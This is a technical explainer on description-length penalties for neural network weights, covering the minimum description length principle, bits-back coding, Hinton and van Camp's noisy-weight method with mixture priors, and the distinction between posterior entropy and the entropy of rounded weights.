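# Differentiable description-length penalties for neural network weights

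## Why the length of a network's weights has no gradient

A description-length penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows with the number of bits needed to write down the network's weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine what the network computes. Training sets them by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The argument for penalising length comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model.

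Researchers want such a penalty mainly because they expect a network with a short description to do better on new data. It should also make files smaller, since the weights of language models often take up two to six times as much space as their information requires, according to *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026). And it might give some control over which solution training finds. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data or by finding a general rule, and that memorising uses up more of the weights.

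A count of bits changes in jumps, though, and gradient descent needs slopes.

### Sending the labels

The standard way to define description length exactly is to imagine a sender transmitting data to a receiver in as few bits as possible. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) works through an example with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Both sides have the same 60,000 images, but only the sender has the labels, which identify the digit in each image, and the sender has to transmit them. With no model, all ten digits are equally likely, so each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the whole set takes about 199,000 bits.

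A network that recognises digits can bring this down. If the receiver had the network, he could run it on the images himself, and the sender would have to pay only for the places where its predictions fall short. But the receiver cannot train the network without the labels. He knows its architecture, which the two agreed on beforehand, and nothing about its weights, so the sender has to transmit those first. This is a two-part code:

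$$L_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{L(w)}_{\text{weight cost}} + \underbrace{L(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, w)}_{\text{data cost}}$$

The two lengths trade off against each other. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with curves fitted to points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no errors to send, but it has as many coefficients as there are points. A straight line has only two coefficients but may leave large errors. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the shortest total length, and one would also expect such a polynomial to predict new points best.

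A simple counting argument supports treating compression as a sign of learning. There are only two one-bit messages, four two-bit messages, and so on, so very few data sets can have short descriptions, whatever code the two parties fix in advance. Grünwald calculates that the chance of shortening a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. If a network plus its corrections takes many fewer bits than the bare labels, luck is a poor explanation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that researchers dispute how far this argument applies to modern networks, which often have more weights than training examples.

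The weights can easily take far more bits to describe than everything else. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, so a network of a million weights takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier compare this with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. Sending its labels without a model takes only 166,000 bits, so sending the network takes about 200 times as many. A useful penalty on the weights' description length has to be based on a much more compact code.

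### Why probability p costs −log₂ p bits

Suppose every weight must take one of four values, 0, 0.5, −0.5 or 1, and the sender and receiver assign these values probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They can agree on the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split a run of bits into codewords without separators. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length is −log₂ of the value's probability.

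This holds for codes in general. Because no codeword may begin with another, a codeword of length L takes up a fraction 2^−L of all possible bit strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than one (the Kraft inequality). Short codewords are therefore limited, just as probability is, and every choice of codeword lengths corresponds to a probability distribution. When −log₂ p is not a whole number, arithmetic coding avoids rounding each symbol separately by encoding the entire sequence as one block. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that rounding then adds at most 2 bits to the whole message, so we can treat code lengths as fractional from here on.

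The data cost follows at once. A classification network outputs a probability for every possible label. If it gives the correct digit probability 0.9, that label costs 0.15 bits. At probability 0.1 the label costs 3.3 bits, the same as with no model, and at 0.01 it costs 6.6. Summed over the training set, the data cost is

$$L(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, w) = -\sum_i \log_2 p_w(y_i \mid x_i),$$

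where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. This is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that people who train classifiers minimise anyway. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) makes the same identification for language models, whose "labels" are the next pieces of text. Training software usually takes natural logarithms and so reports the length in nats; Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, convert to bits by dividing by ln 2, which makes one nat about 1.44 bits. Half of the two-part code is thus already present in every ordinary training run. It is also smooth. Move a weight slightly and every predicted probability moves slightly, so the data cost has a gradient.

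To encode the weights, the two parties need a probability distribution over weight values, called the prior, which they agree on before seeing the labels. In the example, the prior is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8. Under a prior P, a weight w takes −log₂ P(w) bits to encode.

Two averages of these lengths come up constantly. The entropy of a distribution is its average code length when the code fits it exactly:

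$$H(P) = -\sum_w P(w) \log_2 P(w).$$

For the four-value prior this is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per weight, a little less than the 2 bits of a fixed-length code for four values. The other average concerns a code that fits badly. Suppose the weights actually fall on all four values equally often. Their entropy is 2 bits, but the agreed codewords cost (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits on average. The excess of 0.25 bits is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the actual distribution Q from the prior P:

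$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w) \log_2 \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping Q and P generally changes its value. For continuous weights, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities. The KL divergence between two densities can still be interpreted as an excess code length, even though sending a single real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

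### A cost made of steps

So the sender has to round the weights. To encode six trained weights, for example, the sender rounds each one to the nearest of the four permitted values and looks up that value's codeword.

| Trained weight | Rounded to | Codeword | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.31 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.58 | −0.5 | 110 | 3 |
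| 0.90 | 1 | 111 | 3 |

The weights take 11 bits to encode. The third weight, 0.31, rounds to 0.5, and lowering it to 0.26 changes neither the rounded value nor the total. Just below 0.25, it rounds to 0, its codeword shrinks to one bit, and the total drops to 10. If the weight increases instead, the total stays at 11 until the weight reaches 0.75, then rises to 12. The total is therefore a step function of this weight, with a derivative of zero on each flat section and no derivative at the jumps.

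Gradient descent adds the slope of the data cost to the slope of the weight cost and steps downhill. The second slope is zero for almost every setting of the weights, so training runs exactly as it would with no penalty. The third weight, at 0.26, is very close to a value that would take one bit less to encode, but the gradient doesn't reflect that.

The length is still constant between crossings if the sender fits the code to the weights by counting how often each rounded value occurs and setting the codeword lengths from those frequencies. Not counting the bits for the frequency table, the six weights then take about 10.8 bits, which falls to about 7.5 when the third weight crosses 0.25. The drop is larger than before because changing the frequencies also changes the codeword lengths for the other weights.

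A finer grid doesn't help either. Halving the spacing makes the flat steps shorter but adds about one bit per weight, because the entropy of finely rounded values rises by one bit each time the spacing halves. By the same formula, *LazyWeights* (2026) calculates that a grid 1.5 times as coarse should save 0.58 bits per weight, although the measured saving was 0.46 on one language model with weights of about 4 bits, where the formula is only approximate. Grünwald explains that in classical statistical models with n data points, a spacing of about 1/√n is fine enough, which works out at ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, or roughly 8 bits for 60,000 examples. A finer grid uses extra bits to encode differences too small to detect from the data. Neural networks break the assumptions behind that figure, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Urdshals and colleagues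 prove a version for such models in which the learning coefficient, a measure of this redundancy, replaces half the parameter count.

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) described one way to limit the information in a network, which is to round the weights and give each a code length of −log p. They set this method aside because the code length of a weight "does not have a smooth derivative", which makes the search difficult. In *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, Barth and von Petersenn (2025) still call this the core problem in applying description length to networks trained by gradient descent.

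In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) minimised a true two-part code without gradients. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of small networks and keeps the better ones. Each run occupied 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while their gradient-descent comparisons finished on a personal computer in under an hour. On strings of correctly matched brackets, they started the search from a network that solves the task exactly and takes 113 bits to describe. With the MDL objective, the search ended at 113 bits and within 0.1% of the best possible test loss. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, it ended at 753 bits and a test loss 7.5% above the optimum, and with a penalty on their squares, at 1,140 bits and 10.7%. These are tiny networks on artificial languages, so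 the result is little evidence about larger networks, but it is a good reason to want the same objective in a form that gradient descent can use.

A prequential code avoids sending the weights at all. The sender transmits the labels in sequence, each predicted by a model trained on the earlier ones, and the receiver repeats the training as the labels arrive. This gives a description length for a whole training procedure, but not the term needed here, which would push the weights towards a shorter description during training.

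### Three escapes and two questions

Researchers have replaced the staircase in three main ways.

Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight's rounded value with a probability distribution whose centre and width are trainable. The penalty on the weight becomes the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior. The width plays the role of the grid spacing, since a broad distribution amounts to a weight stated imprecisely. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the divergence is a smooth function of the centre and width. The divergence counts as a length in bits only because of the bits-back argument, by which the receiver recovers the random bits used to pick each weight.

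A second approach relaxes a discrete count. Barth and von Petersenn start from a code that uses a fixed number of bits for every non-zero weight, so the length depends only on how many non-zero weights there are. They then replace the count with something that varies continuously, such as the sum of the probabilities that each weight is switched on. Rounding can be relaxed in a similar way, by replacing hard assignments to grid values with soft ones.

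The remaining option is to use a smooth quantity that rises and falls with length but isn't a count. *Float8@2bits* (2026) lowers the entropy of rounded weights by penalising the sum of their absolute values. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that the minimum of a suitably scaled measure of weight size, taken over all networks that compute a given function, matches the length of the shortest program for that function up to a comparatively small error.

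All of these methods face the same two questions: is the gradient right, and is the quantity that training minimises really a description length?

A gradient is correct if it equals, exactly or on average, the slope of the objective that the method is meant to minimise. Many useful procedures fail this test. The straight-through estimator, a common trick for training with rounded weights, rounds the weights in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if they had not been rounded. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) describes it as an empirically effective heuristic. But it replaces a derivative of zero with a made-up value, which can be misleading. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) gives an example with two rounded weights in which the estimated gradient pushes the first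 weight up while the second is just below 0.5, and down once the second reaches 0.5, so the first keeps reversing direction if the second hovers around that boundary.

A quantity is a description length if a receiver could rebuild the model from that many bits, using only what the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. That agreement includes a prior. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, stress that the choice of prior is potentially arbitrary and determines which networks count as simple. The sum of squared weights, the penalty known as weight decay, is a code length (up to a constant) only when both parties adopt a Gaussian prior and round every weight to the same fine grid, as Hinton and van Camp showed. On the table's coarse grid, shrinking the third weight from 0.31 to 0.26 lowers the sum of squares but saves no bits.

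A small weight can take more bits to describe than a larger one. Abudy and colleagues warn that a network can store information in the later digits of a number close to zero. Their encoding writes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 becomes 1/10, which has a short description, while 0.02234 becomes 1117/50,000, which has a much longer one. A penalty on size is larger for 0.1.

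## Noisy weights and the 1993 code of Hinton and van Camp

Hinton and van Camp were concerned about small data sets, where they expected good predictions only when the weights contain much less information than the training outputs. Limiting that information during training requires a differentiable penalty on the weights. Weight decay is differentiable, so they began by working out what kind of code it corresponds to.

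### Weight decay as a crude code

Their networks output real numbers rather than labels. For each training case the sender therefore transmits an error, the difference between the correct output d and the network's output y, and the receiver adds it to y to get d. She rounds the errors to a very fine grid of spacing t. Suppose the two of them agree to treat errors as draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_d. On a fine grid, the probability of one rounded value is close to the height of the bell curve times t, so the code length in nats is

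$$-\ln\big(t\,p(d-y)\big) = -\ln t + \ln\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_d\big) + \frac{(d-y)^2}{2\sigma_d^2}.$$

Only the last term depends on the network, so under this code the errors take the fewest bits when the squared error is smallest.

The same code works for the weights. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation σ_w, and a fixed grid, the total comes to

$$C = \sum_c \frac{(d_c-y_c)^2}{2\sigma_d^2} + \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{2\sigma_w^2} + \text{constant},$$

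where c runs over the training cases and i over the weights. This is squared-error training with weight decay. Multiplying through by 2σ_d² shows that the strength of the decay is σ_d²/σ_w², the expected variance of the errors divided by the expected variance of the weights. Hinton and van Camp advise against guessing this ratio and suggest trying several values on held-out data, which is how people usually set weight decay anyway. Weight decay was already known to improve generalisation, and they took that as support for the MDL principle, even in this crude form.

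The code is crude because it uses the same grid spacing t for every weight, and t has to be small compared with σ_w. The term −ln t drops out of the gradient only because t is fixed, yet it makes up most of the description length. With σ_w = 1 and t = 0.001, the spacing accounts for about 10 bits per weight, while moving a weight from 0.5 to zero saves 0.18 bits. Many weights don't need three decimal places. If a weight could shift by 0.1 with no visible effect on the predictions, a grid spacing of 0.1 would be enough, and the 10 bits would fall to 3.3. The weight decay penalty depends on how probable a weight's value is under the prior, but not on how precisely the value needs to be stated. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits".

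### Getting the random bits back

Hinton and van Camp made the precision of each weight trainable by adding noise to it. Each weight then has a Gaussian distribution Q with a trainable mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q. Researchers now call Q the variational posterior.

The bits-back argument explains why this shortens the description, even though the sender seems to need two numbers per weight instead of one. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the coding scheme to Wallace, who published it in 1990, and the name to Hinton and van Camp.

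*Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) gives the simplest case. Suppose a sender can describe something in two equally good ways, each taking E bits. She also has an unrelated file to transmit, already compressed so well that its bits look random. She uses the next bit of the file to choose between the descriptions. The receiver decodes the description, repeats the sender's procedure to find the two options, and recovers the file's bit from her choice. The E bits have carried both the description and one bit of the file, so the description's net length is E − 1 bits.

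With noisy weights there are many acceptable values to choose from instead of two:

1. The sender trains the network and arrives at a distribution Q for each weight.
2. She uses random bits to pick one precise value w from each Q, on a fine grid of spacing t. This takes −log₂(t·Q(w)) random bits.
3. She sends w with a code based on the prior P, at a cost of −log₂(t·P(w)) bits.
4. She sends the errors that the network makes with the weights she picked.
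5. The receiver decodes the weights and the errors and reconstructs the correct outputs for the whole training set.
6. He now has the same training data as the sender. He runs the same learning algorithm, arrives at the same Q, and works out which random bits must have led her to w.

Ordinary compression software can do step 2. Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, explains that a good compressor turns samples from a distribution into bits that look like fair coin tosses. Running the compressor's decoder on real coin tosses therefore produces a sample from the distribution, and encoding that sample returns the tosses.

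The net cost of a weight is what the sender paid in step 3 minus what the receiver got back in step 6. Both amounts contain −log₂ t, so the grid spacing cancels. Averaged over the values that the sender might have picked, the cost in nats is

$$\int Q(w)\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

This is the weight KL. When Q and P are both Gaussian, it has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2-\sigma_p^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

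If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, sending the weight on a grid of spacing 0.001 takes 11.5 bits on average. The receiver recovers 8.7 bits, so the net length is 2.8 bits. A grid a thousand times finer adds 10 bits to both amounts and leaves the net length unchanged. Doubling the weight's standard deviation to 0.2 reduces the net length to 1.8 bits. Raising it to 1, the same as the prior's, reduces the net length to 0.18 bits, and moving the mean to 0 as well reduces it to zero.

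The formula is smooth in both trainable numbers. Its slope with respect to the mean is (μ_q − μ_p)/σ_p², which acts as weight decay towards the prior's mean. Its slope with respect to the standard deviation is σ_q/σ_p² − 1/σ_q, which is negative whenever the weight is narrower than the prior, so gradient descent on the weight KL widens the noise. But noise on an important weight makes the errors larger, so gradient descent on the data term narrows its distribution. Training settles each weight's precision where these two effects balance.

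However, the weight KL is a description length only if the receiver has the correct outputs for the training set, which he needs to rerun the training in step 6. Someone who downloads a network without its training data gets no bits back. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) makes this objection to treating the weight KL as a file size. In its alternative, the sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate the same long list of random weight settings from the prior, and the sender transmits only the position of a setting that approximates a draw from Q. A list of about e^KL settings is long enough, so the position takes about KL nats, but no computer could search such a list for a whole network at once.

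Bits-back coding can work on a file that contains only weights if the receiver can recover the random choice from them. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, did this with language models already pruned with SliceGPT. In these models, one can rotate certain weight matrices and undo the rotation in the next ones without changing any output. The sender uses bits already written to pick a random rotation, and the receiver identifies it with a standard matrix decomposition. This reduced the file size by 3–5%. However, the method exploits an exact redundancy in the model and doesn't use a noise distribution learned during training.

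### Exact derivatives without sampling

The training objective, which researchers now call the variational objective, is the expected data cost plus the weight KL. The weight KL is easy to differentiate. The expected data cost is harder, because it is an average over every value the noisy weights might take. One could estimate it by drawing random weights many times, but Hinton and van Camp found a way to calculate it directly for networks with one hidden layer, linear output units, and a squared-error cost.

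For one training case, each hidden unit adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a noisy weight. The inputs are fixed numbers and the weights are independent Gaussians, so the sum is exactly Gaussian, with mean Σμ_i x_i and variance Σσ_i² x_i². The hidden unit then applies an S-shaped function to the sum. The mean and variance of the result have no simple formula, but they depend only on the mean and variance of the sum. Hinton and van Camp computed them in advance for a grid of values of these two quantities and stored them in a table.

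An output unit adds up the hidden outputs, each multiplied by another noisy weight. Write μ_h and V_h for the mean and variance of hidden output h, and μ_w and V_w for those of its outgoing weight. All of these quantities are independent of one another, so the output's mean and variance are

$$\mu_y = \sum_h \mu_w\,\mu_h, \qquad V_y = \sum_h \left(\mu_w^2 V_h + \mu_h^2 V_w + V_h V_w\right).$$

The expected squared error is then (d − μ_y)² + V_y. This is exact even if the output is not Gaussian, because the expected squared error depends only on the output's mean and variance for a given target d. A second table holds the derivatives needed to pass gradients back through the hidden units.

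Mistakes in such derivatives are easy to miss because gradient descent often makes progress even when its gradients are slightly wrong. Hinton and van Camp therefore changed each parameter by a small step and checked that the cost changed by the step times the calculated gradient. They used the same check to determine how large the tables had to be, and found that 300 by 300 entries with interpolation were accurate enough. So for this kind of network, the calculated gradient is the true slope of the objective, apart from small interpolation errors.

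The noise also smooths out steps in the network. A threshold unit, which outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, has no useful gradient with fixed weights. With noisy weights, it has a probability of outputting 1 that changes smoothly with the means and variances of the weights. Hinton and van Camp conclude that a distribution over weights is easier to optimise than a single setting.

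The calculation fails at a second hidden layer. That layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are random and not Gaussian. Their weighted sum is therefore not Gaussian either, and its mean and variance are no longer enough to look up the result in a table. The second layer's units also share these random inputs, so their outputs vary together and the variances no longer add.

Treating such outputs as independent can make the estimated variance badly wrong. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give an example in which m hidden units all carry the same random number, with variance 1, and the output is their average. The output's variance is also 1, but assuming independence gives 1/m, which is a hundred times too small for a hundred units. They note that computing a network's exact output distribution is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find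 a method that stays fast as networks grow. Their own method tracks how the units vary together, but it is still approximate for deep networks because it replaces each layer's outputs with a Gaussian.

Exact methods still cannot handle networks much deeper than they could in 1993. In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) calculate the entire output distribution without sampling. Their method also works with cost functions other than squared error, but it handles only one noisy hidden layer followed by fixed output weights. They report that errors build up in the layer-by-layer Gaussian approximations, and that one well-known version is significantly distorted after five layers. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* observes that earlier variational methods suited only a few simple architectures, and instead uses gradients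 estimated from random samples, which work for most networks.

### A prior that follows the weights

So far the prior has been a fixed Gaussian. If its mean and width fit the weights badly, every weight takes more bits to encode. Hinton and van Camp therefore trained the prior's mean and variance by gradient descent along with everything else. They admitted that this is "a funny kind of prior", since it depends on the data. The receiver can't decode anything without the prior, so strictly its parameters belong in the message. They left these parameters out of the description length, which makes little difference when a few numbers serve hundreds of weights.

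A single Gaussian prior still fits poorly if the weights form clusters. Suppose nine weights in ten have means of 0, the rest have means of 1, and all have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best single Gaussian must cover both clusters, and each weight then takes an average of 2.6 bits to encode. A prior made of two narrow Gaussians, one on each cluster, reduces this to about 0.47 bits, which is the average needed to specify which cluster a weight belongs to.

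Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, had already used mixture priors of this sort with ordinary noise-free weights. Their penalty on a weight is the negative logarithm of its probability density under a mixture of Gaussians,

$$-\ln \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(w),$$

where π_j is the share of the mixture that belongs to Gaussian j. The gradient pulls each weight towards the centres of the Gaussians that best account for it, and a narrower Gaussian pulls harder. The Gaussians move and narrow in turn to fit the weights around them. Groups of weights end up with nearly equal values, without anyone having decided beforehand which weights belong together.

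They tested this in a conference paper, *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*. In one task, a network received a random 10-bit pattern and a copy shifted by one place, and had to classify the shift as left or right. With only 100 training cases, networks without a penalty got 67.3% of the test cases right on average. Weight elimination, a penalty that mainly removes small weights, raised this to 89.8%, and a mixture of ten Gaussians raised it to 97.1%. The typical trained mixture had no significant cluster at zero, so a penalty designed to remove weights suited this problem poorly.

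Their other task was to predict the yearly number of sunspots, and the mixture also gave the lowest error there. This advantage may not be robust. A recent rerun of the task, cybertronai's *Sunspots time-series prediction with soft weight-sharing*, found average test errors over five runs of 0.00420 with the mixture and 0.00422 with weight decay, a difference well within the variation between runs. The weights did cluster as expected, with about 100 of the 208 near zero and about 50 near 0.27. The rerun estimated that most of the weights would need only two or three bits each, but it didn't round them and measure how much the error rose.

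Combining such a mixture with noisy weights raises a new difficulty. The KL divergence of a Gaussian from a mixture of Gaussians has no closed form, because the formula contains a sum inside a logarithm. Hinton and van Camp replaced it with an upper bound that they derived from another bits-back code. Let G_i be the KL divergence of the weight's distribution from Gaussian i alone, which the closed form gives. The sender picks Gaussian i at random with probability r_i, tells the receiver which one she picked, at a cost of −ln π_i, and sends the weight using that Gaussian, at a net cost of G_i. The receiver later recovers the random bits behind her pick, so the expected cost is

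$$\sum_i r_i\left(G_i - \ln \pi_i + \ln r_i\right).$$

Choosing r_i in proportion to π_i e^(−G_i) makes this as small as possible and turns it into

$$\hat{G} = -\ln \sum_i \pi_i\, e^{-G_i}.$$

The expression has the same form as the free energy of a physical system, and Hinton and van Camp borrowed the derivation from statistical mechanics. The expression is never smaller than the true KL divergence, so training minimises the exact expected length of a valid code, though a slightly shorter one may exist. Later work on transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, has used mixture priors again.

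### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the whole method on one problem, predicting how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 numbers that describe it. They trained on only 105 molecules and kept 420 for testing, because a limit on the information in the weights should help most when data are scarce. The network had 4 hidden units and 521 weights, about five for every training case. The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians.

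Hinton and van Camp measured relative error, the squared error on the test set divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean. A value of 1 means the network has learned nothing useful.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training data | 0.317 |
| Network, weight decay raised gradually and tuned on the test data | 0.291 |
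| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, penalty on squares tuned on the test data | 0.291 |
| Network, noisy weights with the mixture prior | 0.286 |

Hinton and van Camp trained with noisy weights five times and reported the run with the lowest total description length, rather than the lowest test error. They did not need to search for a penalty coefficient because the code sets the balance between weights and errors. The trained weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, and the prior had adapted to match them.

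The method improves enormously on an unpenalised network, but any sensible penalty achieves most of that improvement. Weight decay tuned on the test data comes within 0.005 of the method's result, and so does plain linear regression tuned the same way. Hinton and van Camp called weight decay tuned in this way "cheating", but it shows how little room there was for improvement on this data set. They claimed only that their method was slightly better than simple weight decay on at least one task, and said it would take many more experiments to find out whether it was competitive.

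Even this result required introducing the weight cost gradually. When Hinton and van Camp applied the full cost from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and negative. The network then predicted the training mean for every input, using only the bias of its output unit, a constant added to the output. Early in training, discarding the information in the weights is an easy way to lower the total cost, and the optimiser rarely recovers from this. To let the network learn something before the full weight cost applied, they multiplied that cost by a coefficient that began at 0.05 and rose to 1 in twelve stages, with 100 updates at each stage before the last.

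The useless solution, with a relative error of about 1, had the lowest total description length of all the solutions Hinton and van Camp found. The gradual schedule worked because it led the optimiser to a solution with a longer total description length. They described this as "a serious embarrassment", either for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

When the error code is fitted to the errors, the description length of the errors for N cases is (N/2) ln(mean squared error) nats plus a constant. For 105 cases, cutting the squared error tenfold saves about 174 bits, or a third of a bit for each of the 521 weights. Under a single Gaussian prior, a weight whose noise is a tenth as wide as the prior adds at least 2.6 bits, so about 67 such weights would use up the saving.

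When all the weights are equal, however, the adaptive prior can place one of its Gaussians on top of them, and their description length drops almost to zero. The useful solution shortens the description of the errors by an amount proportional to the number of cases, so more data for the same network should favour it, but Hinton and van Camp didn't test this. Later researchers ran into a similar outcome, collapse to the prior, in much larger networks.

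One plausible cause is that Hinton and van Camp gave every weight its own independent noise, which makes Q what researchers now call a mean-field posterior. When several weights can shift together without changing the predictions, independent noise can't represent this, so the code uses bits on distinctions that don't matter. The physicist David MacKay had told them that correlations between weights are significant when one trains a network normally and then fits a Gaussian around the result. They hoped training with noise would push the network towards solutions in which the weights are independent, and they were still running simulations to test this.

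Honkela and Valpola state that, for a given prior, the bits-back code is shortest when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Any other Q lengthens the code by its KL divergence from that posterior. The useless solution may therefore have had the shorter code only because independent Gaussians describe the useful networks so badly. If so, a better-fitting family of distributions could reverse the order.

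## What prior entropy and posterior entropy mean for weights

The weight KL compares a weight's trained distribution Q with the prior P. Q and P each have an entropy, and researchers often discuss weight penalties in terms of entropy alone. This is risky for continuous weights, because the entropy of a continuous distribution isn't a code length.

### How an entropy can be negative

For weights that take a finite set of values, entropy can't fall below zero. The continuous version, called differential entropy, can:

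$$h(Q) = -\int Q(w)\,\ln Q(w)\,dw.$$

The differential entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is ½ ln(2πeσ²), whatever its mean. A standard deviation of 1 gives 1.419 nats, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives −0.884 nats. The entropy is negative when σ is below about 0.24. A narrow density has to be tall to enclose an area of one, and where the density exceeds 1, its logarithm is positive, which lowers the entropy.

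A message length cannot be negative, but differential entropy can, because it doesn't account for the precision to which the weight is sent. If the sender rounds the weight to a fine grid of spacing t, specifying it takes about h(Q) − ln t nats, and differential entropy omits the −ln t. With t = 0.001, −ln t is 6.91 nats, so the weight with standard deviation 0.1 takes 6.02 nats, or 8.7 bits. The receiver recovered these same 8.7 bits in the bits-back example.

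Differential entropy also depends on the units. If we measure the weights in units a thousand times smaller, so that 0.5 becomes 500, every weight's differential entropy rises by ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, although the network is the same. The difference between two entropies doesn't change, because both rise by the same amount. The KL divergence doesn't change either, as long as we convert the prior to the new units too. So a single differential entropy means little as a code length, but differences and KL divergences can be meaningful.

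### One weight, worked through

The logarithm in the weight KL splits it into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \underbrace{-\int Q(w)\ln P(w)\,dw}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \; - \; \underbrace{h(Q)}_{\text{posterior entropy}}.$$

Apart from the grid term, the cross-entropy is what the sender pays for the weight and the posterior entropy is what the receiver gets back. When both distributions are Gaussian, the cross-entropy is

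$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma_p^2) + \frac{\sigma_q^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The table uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose entropy is 1.419 nats. All values are in nats.

| Posterior mean and standard deviation | Posterior entropy | Prior entropy minus posterior entropy | Cross-entropy | Weight KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | −0.884 | 2.303 | 1.049 | 1.933 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.693 | 1.169 | 0.443 |
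| 2 and 0.1 | −0.884 | 2.303 | 2.924 | 3.808 |

The first weight is the one from the bits-back example, and its KL is 1.933 nats, or 2.79 bits. Widening its noise to a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the cross-entropy by only 0.12 nats but raises the posterior entropy by 1.61 nats, so the KL falls to 0.443 nats.

The weight KL can differ from the drop in entropy from prior to posterior because the entropy drop doesn't depend on the mean. The first and third weights have the same drop but very different KLs. Prior entropy, here 1.419 nats, is the average code length of a weight drawn from the prior. A weight near 0.5 is closer to the centre than most such draws, so it takes fewer nats than this to encode, while a weight near 2 takes more.

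The data determine how wide the noise can be. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, derive the best width from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. For a single weight, suppose moving it by δ from its best value increases the description length of the data by ½cδ² nats. With the prior above, the variance that minimises the sum of this description length and the weight KL is 1/(c + 1). A curvature of c = 99 gives the standard deviation of 0.1 in the table, and c = 3 gives 0.5.

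### Two penalties with one name

The posterior entropy enters the weight KL with a minus sign, so the Bayesian penalty decreases as that entropy rises. A penalty designed for compression lowers the entropy of the rounded weights. These aims don't contradict each other, because the two entropies belong to different distributions. Posterior entropy describes how far a single weight could move, while the entropy of the rounded weights describes how much the values vary across the network.

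Suppose a thousand weights all have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Each weight has high posterior entropy, and the means rounded to the nearest tenth have zero entropy because they are all 0.5. Both methods would give this network a low penalty. If the means were instead widely scattered and the standard deviations were 0.001, the posterior entropies would be very low, the entropy of the rounded means would be high, and both methods would give the network a high penalty.

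"Weight entropy penalty" could therefore refer to either method, and confusing them reverses the sign of the entropy term. If someone added the posterior entropy to the loss as a penalty, gradient descent could lower the loss without limit by shrinking the noise towards zero, while the weight KL grew without limit.

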